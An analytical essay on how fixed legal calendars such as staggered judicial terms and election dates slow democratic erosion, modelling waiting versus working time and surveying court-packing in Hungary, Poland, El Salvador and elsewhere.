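# Fixed institutional calendars as a limit on the speed of democratic erosion

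## What democratic erosion is and what could set its pace

Democratic erosion is the step-by-step weakening of elections, rights and checks on power by an elected government. Many political scientists call it democratic backsliding. Its main form is what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo named executive aggrandizement, in which a president or prime minister gathers power by weakening the courts, the legislature and other checks one at a time, mostly through laws and appointments that each look regular. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, defines aggrandizement more narrowly, as an incumbent's attack on both horizontal accountability (to courts, the legislature and auditors) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition) at roughly the same time, while democratic institutions stay formally in place. A government that reorganises its courts but leaves the press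 and the electoral commission alone may just be experimenting within democratic bounds.

Hungary is a standard example. Viktor Orbán and his party Fidesz took power in 2010. Over the following years they weakened judicial institutions, changed the electoral rules and repressed civil liberties, as Williamson, Akor and Edgell recount in *Democracy in Trouble*. Hungary still had elections and a sitting parliament. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg dates the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018, eight years after Orbán took office.

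A coup can destroy a democracy much faster than erosion does. Chile's armed forces seized power in a single day in September 1973. V-Dem scores countries every year on an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1, and a table in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2018) shows Chile falling from 0.71 before the coup to 0.07 in 1974. Hungary's score fell by 0.12 on the same scale over the ten years from 2006 to 2015.

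The extra years matter because they give opponents time to remove the eroding incumbent, the elected leader or party that carries out the erosion. Laebens counted 26 attempts at executive aggrandizement in democracies between 1989 and 2019. Only a minority of the 26 ended in democratic breakdown through the incumbent's takeover, and in most the incumbent eventually left office. Repair is much rarer than removal. Somer and McCoy (2026) find that of 25 countries with at least one episode of backsliding since 1990, four have returned to their original quality of democracy. Opponents' time is also limited. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues write in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* that the prospects for resistance change at around one decade.

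### Three routes, and the dates an incumbent meets on each

Riedl and her co-authors compare fifteen countries and find three institutional routes to executive aggrandizement. They add a fourth pattern, elite collusion, in which rival parties share out the offices, and which may or may not end with a dominant executive. Their framework covers institutions and opposition but not dates. But an incumbent on any of the three routes faces fixed calendars, meaning legal rules that set when a step may happen or when an office falls vacant, regardless of anyone's efforts.

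The most common route is legislative capture, in which a leader with a disciplined party uses a parliamentary majority to pass laws and constitutional changes that strip other institutions of their independence. The cases are Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India, Serbia and Moldova. A leader taking this route probably faces more fixed calendars than one taking any other. The party has to win a legislative election first, and if its majority is too small to amend the constitution, it may have to wait for the next one. Bills must pass during legislative sessions and go through the required readings, amendments may need a set interval or a second vote, and judges and heads of regulators stay in office until their terms expire. But a large enough majority can rewrite many of these rules, and those on judicial appointments are often among the first it changes.

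Plebiscitary override suits a president who is popular but has no legislative majority. When Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in 1998, his party and its allies held about a third of the seats in the legislature; Rafael Correa's party in Ecuador held none. Both men asked voters to approve a special assembly that would write a new constitution. Riedl and colleagues report that within two years of taking office, both had obtained the Supreme Court's consent and won supermajorities in the assemblies, the assemblies had displaced the elected legislatures, and both men had won the fresh elections that followed. This route lets an incumbent avoid the ordinary amendment procedure and the wait for a hostile congress's term to end. Each referendum or election still needs time for notice and a campaign, and a defeat adds further delay. Voters rejected Chávez's proposal for indefinite re-election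 in 2007, and it took him two years to get a version of it passed.

A president who doesn't control the legislature and lacks the votes to win a referendum can still try an executive power grab. The sudden form is a self-coup, as in Tunisia in 2021, when President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament. In the slower form, the executive rules by decree, fills independent agencies with loyalists and turns tax offices and regulators on opponents. Few fixed dates limit either form. The main ones are the expiry of emergency powers, the end of terms for officials the president may not dismiss, and the next election. Although an election date can make a leader wait, it can also be a leader's deadline. Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil controlled neither judicial appointments nor the electoral authorities, and voters removed him after one term.

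Incumbents also change the route they use to consolidate power. Saied used a referendum to legitimise the powers he had seized, and Orbán and Chávez obtained decree powers from legislatures their parties already dominated. A fixed date on one route therefore delays an incumbent only if no quicker route is open.

### How long erosion takes

The fullest record of how long democratic declines last is V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which Maerz, Edgell and colleagues describe in *Episodes of regime transformation*. An episode of decline begins in a year when a country's score on the electoral democracy index falls by at least 0.01, and it enters the dataset only if the total loss reaches 0.10. It ends in the last year with a fall of at least 0.01 before the score rises by 0.03 in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or stands still for five years. Under these rules,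 the researchers found 96 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 with a known outcome, 65 ended in breakdown, a much higher share than Laebens found. Her count starts from what elected leaders attempted since 1989, while the dataset tracks falls in score over more than a century, including those caused by coups.

Lührmann and Lindberg used a slightly earlier version of the same method. Of the 202 episodes they found since 1900, 75 percent lasted five years or less and only 10 percent lasted eight or more, but these include coups, foreign invasions and dictatorships that grew harsher. Their table of individual cases is more useful here. It lists 24 episodes, beginning in 1994 or later, in which a democracy declined under someone who had come to power legally. The median length of these episodes works out at about five and a half years, counting the first and last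 year, and the median loss at about 0.03 points a year. Their lengths range from two years in Ecuador to 23 in Russia. Eleven of the 24 run up to 2016, where the data stop, so the true median length is probably longer.

Lührmann and Lindberg also measured the steepest one-year fall in each episode. The median for democracies was 30 percent of the whole scale in the first two waves of decline, which ran to about 1990, and 10 percent in the wave since then.

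Some caution is in order about how much slowness such data can prove, because researchers who study erosion often select for it. *Disruption or Erosion?*, a study based on the same episodes, reserves the word erosion for declines that last more than five years, longer than a usual election period, and calls the rest disruption. Williamson and colleagues set aside forty episodes shorter than three years. Nine of those had started with a coup and eleven more involved a suspended legislature or electoral calendar, but that leaves twenty that were simply short. An average taken after such a cut cannot show that elected leaders are always slow. (The 24 cases above avoid this problem, since Lührmann and Lindberg set no minimum length.)

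The start and end dates also vary with the method. Lührmann and Lindberg date the start of Hungary's decline to 2006, four years before Orbán took power, as do Williamson and her co-authors. Kaufman's *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (2025) gives two other datings, 2011 to 2017 and 2009 to 2022, so the same erosion lasted either seven years or fourteen. Turkey's erosion begins in 2005, 2007 or 2010, depending on the dating, and some specialists think the ruling party was intimidating journalists from 2002.

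### What the scores can and cannot show

The index rests largely on expert judgement. It combines 24 indicators from an annual survey of experts with factual coding of who may vote and which offices are filled by election. Typically, five specialists rate each topic in each country. A statistical model then combines their ratings and estimates the uncertainty, mainly from how much they disagree. According to Williamson and colleagues, only 12 of the 245 episodes of decline in a recent version of the dataset fall within that margin of uncertainty, so disagreement among raters cannot explain most of the recorded declines.

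It would not catch an error that all the raters shared, however. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this objection in a 2024 symposium in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. They examined countable indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the preceding decade. They suggested that one possible reason expert ratings showed more decline was that the experts had become harsher graders while the news was full of alarm about democracy. V-Dem's researchers replied that countable indicators miss much of what incumbents do to erode democracy, since a government can bias the media and the electoral commission in its favour and still hold elections on schedule. They also said they had found no systematic drift towards harsher grading in their own tests.

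The dispute over whether expert raters became harsher concerns the global trend more than any single country. It doesn't take an expert survey to establish that Fidesz changed how Hungary appoints its constitutional judges, for example. The dispute matters somewhat more for measuring pace. If raters did become harsher as alarm spread, they would mark the early years of an episode down too little and the later years too much, and part of the apparent speed would come from their reaction to the news.

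A bigger difficulty for studying calendars is that the index has one value per country per year, so a law that took six weeks looks the same as one that took ten months. The newest edition of the episode data, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes, runs to 2025, and even the fall in the US score that year is a single number for twelve months of events. Years in which the score stays flat are harder still to interpret. The rules allow an episode to stall for several years and resume, and a stall looks the same whether the incumbent was waiting for a judge's term to end, was still looking for people to fill posts, or had decided to keep quiet until after an election. Separating these explanations requires examining cases law by law and vacancy by vacancy.

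### Why it might take years

One explanation for the pace of erosion is fixed dates. Constitutions often stagger terms of office so that no single majority fills all the seats at once, and a leader who respects those terms must stay in power long enough for vacancies to arise. In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court refused to let President Álvaro Uribe stand for a third term. According to *Democratic Erosion and the Courts* (Huq 2018), the court reasoned that with more time in office he would name members of the central bank, the attorney general, the chief prosecutor and many of the court's own judges. The term limit worked because Uribe's time in office ended before the terms of the officials meant to check him. Huq also notes that life tenure for US federal judges creates a lag in appointments, and he concludes that courts at best delay erosion. On this account, a delay may be enough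 if an election or a recession comes in the meantime. But calendars are themselves law, and a government can disregard them. In Poland, the Law and Justice party refused to seat judges whom other parties had already chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, rather than wait for vacancies.

Another explanation is that erosion is slow because it takes a lot of work. Somebody must draft the statutes, find loyal candidates for hundreds of posts, build the tax cases against newspapers and fight the lawsuits that follow. Most of this work would remain even if every fixed term were abolished. Riedl and colleagues observe that a leader needs more time and effort to control a bureaucracy that has more layers and more independent resources. They also find that speed depends on the leader's party, including whether it is a personal vehicle or an established organisation. This finding is consistent with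 a shortage of staff and organisation limiting the pace, but also with other explanations.

The remaining explanation is chosen gradualism, in which incumbents go slowly because small steps provoke less resistance. When a government still governs through parliament, its opponents are unsure whether democracy is in danger, and Riedl and colleagues think this uncertainty is likely to slow the formation of coalitions against it. Kaufman makes a similar point about early attacks whose long-term implications are unclear, and game theorists have modelled the logic formally. Lührmann and Lindberg offer the broadest evidence. As democracy spread around the world, the steepest one-year falls in democracy became smaller, even under leaders who seized power illegally or openly extended it. A growing penalty for being seen to break democratic norms explains this pattern better than judicial terms or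 paperwork do, although Lührmann and Lindberg call the result tentative because it rests on 62 episodes and on observational data.

These explanations can all be true in the same year, but they imply quite different effects from AI, which speeds up work but doesn't move dates. If fixed dates set the pace, faster drafting and vetting would save an incumbent little time, except where they help find a way around a date. If the amount of work sets the pace, AI could save a lot of time. If incumbents move slowly by choice, better tools would change the pace only once they also weakened resistance or made the danger harder to see.

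## How to tell waiting time from working time

Replacing one judge, a single step in capturing a court, involves both waiting time and working time. Waiting time (c, for calendar) lasts until a set date arrives or a required interval ends. Working time (w) is the time people spend searching for candidates, vetting them, drafting papers and fighting lawsuits. If the work cannot begin until the wait is over, the step takes c + w. If people can do the work during the wait, the step takes as long as the longer of the two.

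Suppose the judge's term has 14 months to run and the governing party needs three months to choose a successor. If the party may choose in advance, it will have its judge in 14 months, and vetting candidates ten times faster would save no time. If the law opens nominations only once the seat is empty, filling the seat takes 17 months, and the same faster vetting would save 2.7 of them. Now suppose the party may choose in advance but is so disorganised that it needs 20 months. The seat will then stand empty for six months while the party finishes choosing.

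A fixed calendar is binding if removing it would have let the incumbent act sooner. The judge's term is binding for the party that needs three months and may choose in advance. Abolishing the term would save that party 11 months rather than 14, because it would still need three months to find someone. The term isn't binding for the party that needs 20 months. A constitution can therefore contain many dates that don't delay an incumbent, because a slower process is already under way.

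Erosion takes many such steps, and some of them have to come in order. A government may want friendly judges in place before it rewrites the election law, because the old judges would strike the new law down. Other steps can happen at the same time. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the length of the whole process. Steps outside that chain require money and staff but don't make the process longer. If a government needs three years to take over the courts, it could spend two of those years also taking over public television without delaying anything.

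### The limit on what faster work can save

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as that part takes up time. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a critical path. If a share f of the path is work, and the work goes s times faster, then the whole process goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the whole can never go more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, however good the tools.

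In an invented example, an incumbent's critical path is 60 months long, with 48 months of waiting and 12 months of work that can start only after a wait ends. The incumbent can do the work ten times faster, find a bypass, or do both. A bypass is any move, lawful or not, that achieves a step's result without the wait, such as adding seats to a court instead of waiting for existing ones to fall vacant. Here the bypass removes 36 months of waiting.

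| | Waiting (months) | Work (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Work ten times faster | 48 | 1.2 | 49.2 |
| Bypass only | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Bypass and faster work | 12 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

With the calendar intact, f is 0.2, and tenfold faster work makes the whole process about 1.2 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the process would still take 48 months. The bypass cuts the total to 24 months without any new technology. It also raises f to 0.5, so the same tenfold speedup in work makes the remaining process 1.8 times faster.

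Faster work saves 10.8 months with or without a bypass, but the saving matters more with one because it is a larger share of the total time. Without a bypass, faster work cuts the total from 60 months to 49.2, so an incumbent with a four-year term still faces voters before the job is finished. With a bypass, it cuts the total from 24 months to 13.2, removing nearly half the time in which opponents could organise, sue or win a midterm election.

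The formula gives an upper limit because once the longest chain gets shorter, another chain may become the longest. If the takeover of public television takes 30 months, the bypass in the example shortens the whole process to 30 months, not 24. Some work is also hard to speed up. Suppose six of the 12 months of work are drafting and vetting, which become ten times faster, and the other six are court hearings, which stay at the old speed. The original path then shrinks only to 54.6 months, and the path with the bypass to 18.6.

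Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. People with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early, and Gustafson's law, a later rule in computing, is based on this behavior. An incumbent might similarly open three hundred tax cases against critics where the government could handle only thirty before. The process would take just as long but reach many more people.

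### What each explanation should leave in the record

Nobody can measure c and w directly in a real case, but fixed dates, the amount of work and a deliberate choice to move gradually should each leave different evidence.

If fixed dates set the pace, a government's actions should cluster just after them, with idle periods before. For example, it might have a nominee ready the day a seat falls vacant, or introduce a bill in the first week of the session, after months of no visible work on either. American state governors show a related pattern. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a study of the US states found that governors issue more executive orders between legislative sessions when the other party controls the legislature than when their own does. The breaks occur in both cases, so the calendar seems to matter more when the other party is in control. But the governors were using a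 gap in the calendar, and the clustering is not evidence that they would have acted earlier without it. Clustering after a date shows that the date influenced the timing, but showing that it caused delay also requires signs that the government was ready and wanted to act sooner.

When actions bunch up before a date, it usually means that people are hurrying to beat it rather than waiting for it. *A Race for the Regs*, which examines US federal rulemaking between 1995 and 2014, argues that a party controlling both Congress and the presidency will press agencies to issue rules quickly, to fix its policies in place before an election changes who holds power.

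If the amount of work, rather than the calendar, sets the pace of erosion, there should be backlogs, such as posts that stay empty though no rule prevents an appointment, half-drafted laws, and investigations waiting for the same few prosecutors. A government that hires more lawyers, or returns to office with experienced people, should also move faster under the same calendar.

Elapsed time alone is a poor guide to how much work a task took. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes a study that matched almost 350 US laws giving the Department of the Interior new rulemaking powers with the draft rules that followed. The time between law and draft ranged from a few months to many decades. The breadth of the authority granted was a key factor, and the median for narrow grants was just over a year. This could be because broad grants leave more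 to draft, but it could also be because they give officials more freedom to choose when to act.

Deliberate waiting should show up as pauses when no rule stood in the way and the work was already done. Outsiders can rarely identify these pauses because they can't tell whether an unpublished bill is finished. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter notes that slow US regulations are usually blamed on procedural hurdles and inept officials, and she considers whether agencies deliberately slow some rules down and hurry others along. If they do, some of the delay that observers attribute to procedure is strategic. Observers can easily make the same mistake about an incumbent who is eroding democracy. A leader who holds back an unpopular court bill until after an election appears to be waiting for a date, but the law would have allowed the bill at any time, so the pause counts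 as a choice.

Unscheduled vacancies make it easier to tell waiting from working, because when a judge dies or resigns years early, the government doesn't have to wait for the term to end. A government that names a successor within days was probably waiting for the seat. One that takes months was short of candidates or staff, unless it had a candidate ready and still left the seat empty, in which case it had its own reason to go slowly. Such vacancies are rare, though, and a resignation may not be truly unscheduled if the government pushed for it.

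People with two years to prepare tend to take two years, so in all these comparisons the working time recorded during a long wait can be much longer than the job requires. If a bypass removes the wait, people may work faster than anyone has seen before.

### Why finished cases mislead

Most of what scholars know about the pace of erosion comes from countries where it went far, which are the countries where calendars failed to stop it. An incumbent who was delayed by a fixed date and then lost an election may leave only a dip in the scores, too small to enter the V-Dem episode data. A leader who never tried, because he saw that the judges' terms would outlast his time in office, leaves no trace in the scores.

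Suppose ten incumbents all start on the 60-month path from the example above, in countries that vote every 48 months. Five find the bypass and finish in 24 months. The other five keep to the dates and lose the election. A researcher who studies only completed erosions finds five cases that each took 24 months, half of it spent working. She would conclude that calendars delay an incumbent by about a year, and that tenfold faster work would make erosion 1.8 times faster. But the calendar saved half of the ten democracies, and for an incumbent without a bypass the correct speedup is 1.2 times. Studying only completed cases therefore understates how much calendars limit erosion and overstates the benefit of faster work to a leader who keeps to the dates.

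Laebens removed part of the problem by counting attempts instead of outcomes in her 26 cases, but crediting the calendar with every failure would introduce a different error. Some of the five losers might have lost anyway because of a recession or a scandal, and a leader too unpopular to win an election may also have been too weak to find a way around the calendar. The most informative cases are those in which a calendar visibly delayed a leader who was ready to act, whatever happened to him later. The Colombian court's refusal to let Uribe seek a third term comes close.

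### Why constitutions contain dates at all

Constitutions and statutes contain many restrictions on when lawmakers and agencies may act. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner 2007) calls these restrictions timing rules and observes that legal scholars had mostly overlooked them. *Democracy and time* makes the same complaint about political science. Gersen and Posner note that the timing of a law determines when its costs and benefits arrive and therefore who gets them. They defend timing rules as a way to correct for bad deliberation and to reduce agency problems, in which representatives serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent.

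Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, sets out the traditional view that a constitution keeps people from acting on sudden impulses. It does so partly through delays built into government, such as a second chamber or a veto that only suspends a bill, and partly through slow procedures for amendment. Emotions fade fast, as Elster writes in *Explaining social behavior*, so almost any obstacle to acting at once may be enough. Public authorities rely on this when they make people wait before certain important decisions.

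Cooling off seems a weak remedy against an incumbent who is eroding democracy, because a leader who plans to take over a court across several years is not acting on brief anger. Elster distinguishes sudden passions from standing ones, and both from interest, and the remedies he lists for standing passions are bills of rights and reserved seats in parliament, not delays. A delay can still help if the leader depends on other people's anger, such as that of legislators who would vote for emergency powers the day after an attack but not three months later. Even this is uncertain. Elster recounts an objection from the French assembly of 1789 that a suspensive veto would never make the assembly reconsider, because its vanity would stop it from backing down.

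Theorists call such arrangements self-binding, and their usual model is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison assumes that whoever imposes the limits is wiser than whoever later resists them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew are supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. Elster has similar doubts, because countries mostly write constitutions in a crisis, when nobody is especially clear-headed, and the drafters have interests of their own. He predicted that parliaments which write constitutions would keep the power to amend them for themselves, without requiring a referendum or the agreement of two successive parliaments. Among the post-communist countries of Eastern Europe that he studied, only Romania departed from this, by making a referendum mandatory. So where sitting legislators wrote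 the rules, the slowest amendment procedures may never have existed. An incumbent with a new majority can also claim to be the clear-headed Ulysses, freeing the country from dates that a worse government set.

The second ground, agency problems, fits erosion better. Linz (1990), in *The Perils of Presidentialism*, describes democracy as government pro tempore, or for a limited time, and regards the short interval between elections as probably the best protection against excessive power. *The Temporal Constitution of Democracies*, by Schäfer and Merkel, treats the way democracies organise time as both part of what defines them and a point where they are vulnerable. On this view a wait can work without changing anyone's mind, as long as it outlasts the incumbent. A judge's remaining 14 months therefore matter in relation to how long the government has left. This is why IE University's *The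 Rotation of Power in Constitutional Democracies* counts any move by incumbents to make their own tenure self-perpetuating as an attack on democracy itself. But Linz also observed that presidents who know their time is short feel a sense of urgency, so a limit on tenure can itself be a reason to hurry.

Delay can also come after a decision instead of before it. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, study what they call sunrise amendments, constitutional provisions that take effect only after a long interval. They think the interval can lead legislators to behave disinterestedly. A president who could lengthen only the terms of presidents twenty years from now would have little to gain from trying. But such an amendment, they note, binds a later majority that never voted for it. Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, points out that lawmakers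 will accept a hard reform that takes effect later when they would refuse the same reform today. An incumbent could exploit this by offering reluctant allies a distant starting date. Fagan also describes rules triggered by an event instead of a date, such as a carbon tax that begins only when average temperature passes a threshold. Such a rule sets no fixed wait, and a government that can influence or certify the event can influence the timing.

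All of this assumes that people obey the dates. Elster writes that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint." His example is the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The Continental Congress had asked the delegates to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the existing charter. They wrote a new constitution instead, sent it to state conventions rather than state legislatures, and declared that nine states would be enough to ratify it, although the old rule required all of them. Levinson (2011) asks how constitutional arrangements hold against people who have the power and the wish to change them, and collects the mechanisms by which some become entrenched. In the model, c therefore equals the wait the law prescribes only if a court, an electoral commission or the incumbent's own party would refuse to act early. If all of them would agree to act early, c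 is close to zero.

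## Judicial terms and retirement ages

A new government inherits its judges from earlier ones. Elections and judicial terms run on different schedules, and Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, point out that a government may get no regular vacancy on its highest court while in office. It can accept the existing judges or try to change the court's membership without waiting for a vacancy. The longer the wait would have been, the more time it saves by acting early.

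### The wait that staggered terms impose

Take a court with n seats and terms of T years, with the end dates spread evenly. A seat falls vacant every T/n years. A majority is half of n, rounded down, plus one. An incumbent who starts with no friendly judges and fills every vacancy therefore controls the court after

(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) × T/n years.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution, has 15 judges who serve nine years. A seat falls vacant every 0.6 years, so a new governing party waits 4.8 years to fill the eight seats needed for a majority. Parliament sits for four years, so on this schedule the party has to win two elections before it controls the Tribunal. This assumes that the first vacancy comes 0.6 years after the party takes office. If it comes on the first day, the wait is 4.2 years, which is still longer than one parliamentary term.

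The length of judges' terms affects how long an incumbent must wait to appoint a majority of a court much more than the number of seats does. With nine-year terms, the wait is 5.4 years for a court of five and five years for a court of nine, and it approaches half a term as courts get larger. The Brennan Center's *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (2024) lists terms of nine years for the highest courts of France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Chile, 12 for South Africa and six for South Korea. On a nine-seat court, the wait is 6.7 years with 12-year terms and 3.3 years with six-year terms, which is shorter than the term most governments win in a single election.

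Judges who already side with the incumbent shorten the wait for a majority, and how much depends on when their terms end. Suppose three of the 15 Polish judges side with a party, so that it needs five more. If those three have the most time left, the first five vacancies all come from opponents' seats, and the party has its majority in three years. If they leave first, the party uses its first three appointments to replace them and waits the full 4.8 years. If seats become vacant in random order, the average wait is about 3.7 years.

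In practice, terms also bunch together. Five of the 15 Polish seats came up around the 2015 election. Even spacing would have spread them over three years. Honduras did not stagger its justices' terms until 2001. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026) note in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* that the justices had served four-year terms that coincided with the president's. Each new president therefore started with a new court.

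An incumbent may not need a majority to stop a court from interfering. If striking down a law takes two-thirds of the 15 judges, six friendly judges can keep the law in force, and the wait falls to 3.6 years. Many courts decide cases in small panels, and Kosař and Šipulová observe that controlling the panel that handles elections or the discipline of judges can be enough. But they also warn that appointees sometimes turn out to be independent, in which case the incumbent gains less from the wait than the formula predicts.

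### Life tenure

*Judicial Tenure and Retirements* (Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola, 2023) notes that legal scholars often treat life tenure as the gold standard for protecting judges. Life tenure makes the average wait for a vacancy very long. The Brennan Center puts the average term of US Supreme Court justices since 1993 at 28 years. At that rate, one of the nine seats falls vacant every 3.1 years, and an incumbent who started with no friendly justices would need 15.6 years to gain a five-seat majority.

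The average is a poor guide to any particular presidency, however. If departures come at random at this rate, a president has a 28 percent chance of getting no vacancy in four years and about a 12 percent chance of getting five or more in eight. Franklin Roosevelt's experience shows how wide the range is. In 1937 he asked Congress for the power to add one justice for each sitting justice over 70 who had served ten years and would not retire, which would have given him six new seats immediately. The plan failed, but by the end of 1941, as Kosař and Šipulová recount, deaths and retirements had let him name seven of the nine justices, which nobody could have known in 1937.

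Fixed judicial terms let both the government and the opposition plan. When judges serve nine-year terms, the government knows which seats will open before the next election and can have candidates ready, while the opposition knows how long it has to hold out. Under life tenure, neither side knows when seats will open, and a justice who dislikes the government can try to outlast it.

### How three governments shortened the wait

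Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution and confirm constitutional judges, but a committee with members from every party in parliament chose the nominees. *Designing Resistance* (Bisarya and Rogers, 2023) describes how Fidesz changed the committee's membership to match the parties' shares of seats, which gave it a supermajority there too. Fidesz could then fill each vacancy without the other parties' consent, although the change did not make any vacancy arise sooner.

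Orbán's government then enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the four new seats. Enlargement gives control less quickly than it seems to, because it also raises the number of seats needed for a majority. A party with no allies on an 11-member court needs six seats. After adding and filling four, it needs eight and must still wait for four more to open. If the original judges' nine-year terms are evenly spread, that takes 3.3 years instead of 4.9. To control the court at once, the party would have to add 12 seats. Kosař and Šipulová note that Orbán took several years to gain full control of the court, even though he could amend the constitution at will.

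Fidesz found a faster method for the ordinary courts. In 2012 it cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. This brought retirements forward by up to eight years and freed 274 posts, mostly on the higher courts, where judges tend to be older. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 6 November 2012 that the reform broke EU law, but the government had already removed the judges. The government no longer had to wait for these posts to open, but it still needed time to find candidates for all 274.

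Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election without the votes to amend the constitution. Before the election, the outgoing majority had chosen judges for five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, two of which would not become vacant until after the vote. President Andrzej Duda refused to seat the three judges who had been properly chosen, arguing that the two premature choices invalidated the whole selection. The new majority then filled all five seats, although it was entitled to fill only two. This reduced the number of additional judges it needed for a majority on the tribunal from six to three, and the time needed to appoint them from 3.6 years to 1.8, assuming evenly spaced vacancies.

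A new law also required the Tribunal to hear cases in the order they arrived. Bisarya and Rogers explain that the Tribunal had a long backlog, so it could not reach the government's new statutes for several months. Meanwhile more of the old judges' terms ended, and the party named their successors. The prime minister also refused to publish an unfavourable ruling, which by law becomes binding on publication. These measures meant that the party did not have to wait for the old judges' terms to end before passing its other laws.

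By 2017 a judge friendly to the government, Julia Przyłębska, was running the Tribunal. She sent its vice-president on compulsory leave for the last months of his term. After the justice minister challenged the 2010 election of three other judges, she kept them off cases until their terms ended. With four of the 15 judges sidelined, six made a majority of the remaining 11. Law and Justice therefore had a court it could use within about two years, compared with the 4.8 years the formula gives. It then removed the procedural obstacles, because it now wanted the Tribunal to approve its laws.

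The party also copied the Hungarian retirement reform, cutting the age for Polish judges from 70 to 65 in 2017 and letting the president keep on any judge he chose. This time the European Commission sued at once, and the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the law until the court had ruled. Its final judgment on the Supreme Court came on 24 June 2019. Kosař and Šipulová credit the quick reaction with saving some judges from early retirement and restoring the Supreme Court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, to her post. The Hungarian judgment had come sooner after the reform, within the same year, but the judges had already gone by then. The order suspending the Polish law protected judges before the final judgment.

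El Salvador's legislature was faster than either. On 1 May 2021 it removed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws, and appointed replacements the same day. For a five-seat court with evenly spread nine-year terms, the formula gives 5.4 years. The constitution allows a supermajority to remove judges for causes already set out in law, but the legislators cited only their disagreement with the chamber's rulings on pandemic lockdowns. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, adds that they gave the judges no hearing and skipped the constitution's selection procedure for the successors. Four months later the new judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which six provisions of the constitution prohibited. (Amendments in 2024 and 2025 later removed the remaining limits.)

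The replacements were ready on the day, so the search for candidates did not determine the timing. Bukele had been president since 2019, but his party controlled the legislature only after the elections of early 2021. He therefore had to wait for the legislative election, while the judges' terms hardly delayed him.

### What each bypass requires

Kosař and Šipulová define court-packing as any irregular and deliberate change in who sits on an existing court that creates a new majority or weakens the old one. A government can expand the court, empty it, or swap its judges for others. This definition is broader than that of most American writers, who usually mean adding seats. It excludes reforms that take effect only after their sponsors have probably left office. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court, for example, grew from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, but several presidents and justice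 ministers shared the appointments. An enlargement that slow does little to help an incumbent who wants to change a court quickly.

The table arranges the main methods by the votes they need, from fewest to most.

| Bypass | Votes needed | Example | Time and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to seat judges already chosen | One official to refuse, then an ordinary majority to choose others | Poland, 2015 | Five of 15 seats in the same year |
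| Restrict or delay the court's review of laws | Ordinary majority | Poland's case-order law | Several months' delay for each new case, with no change of judges |
| Retire judges early | Ordinary majority, if a statute sets the age | Poland, 2017 | Immediate vacancies, until the EU court suspended the law |
| Enlarge the court | Ordinary majority, or an amending majority if the constitution fixes the number of seats | Argentina, 1990; Hungary, by 2012 | Four seats at once in each case, short of a majority |
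| Remove judges | Usually a supermajority and a legal cause | El Salvador, 2021 | The whole chamber in one day |

A large majority helps, but an incumbent without one can still save a good deal of time by refusing to act, which may not require a vote. Czech President Václav Klaus severely restricted the Constitutional Court's work between 2003 and 2005 by declining to nominate judges. In 2016 the Republican majority in the US Senate ignored President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, and the next president filled the seat.

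Incumbents can also lower the majority required to appoint or remove judges. Bisarya and Rogers report that Hugo Chávez's party in Venezuela lacked the supermajority needed to appoint Supreme Court judges, so it passed a law that let a simple majority appoint and remove them. The same law increased the number of seats from 20 to 32. Incumbents can also move cases to a new body, whose seats they can fill without waiting for sitting judges to leave. Poland's Law and Justice party created a disciplinary chamber within the Supreme Court and staffed it with its own appointees from the start.

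Adding a few seats to a court usually gives a president a majority only if some justices are already allies or one leaves. President Carlos Menem raised Argentina's Supreme Court from five seats to nine in 1990, which gave him four appointments, one short of a majority. According to Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, a justice then resigned in protest at the enlargement, which opened a fifth seat. Argentines came to call the resulting pro-government bloc the "automatic majority."

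Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán treat the choice of method as a comparison of losses. If a government obeys a hostile court, it loses S₁, mainly in policies it has to give up. If it purges the court openly, it loses V in political damage. If it reforms the court, it loses C in passing the reform, and the reformed court may still impose a loss of S afterwards. The government will purge rather than obey if V is smaller than S₁, and it will prefer reform to a purge if C + S is smaller than V. S₁ grows with every year that hostile judges stay, so longer remaining terms give an incumbent more reason to purge or reform the court rather than wait. Life tenure gives it the most reason, because the judges' terms have no fixed end.

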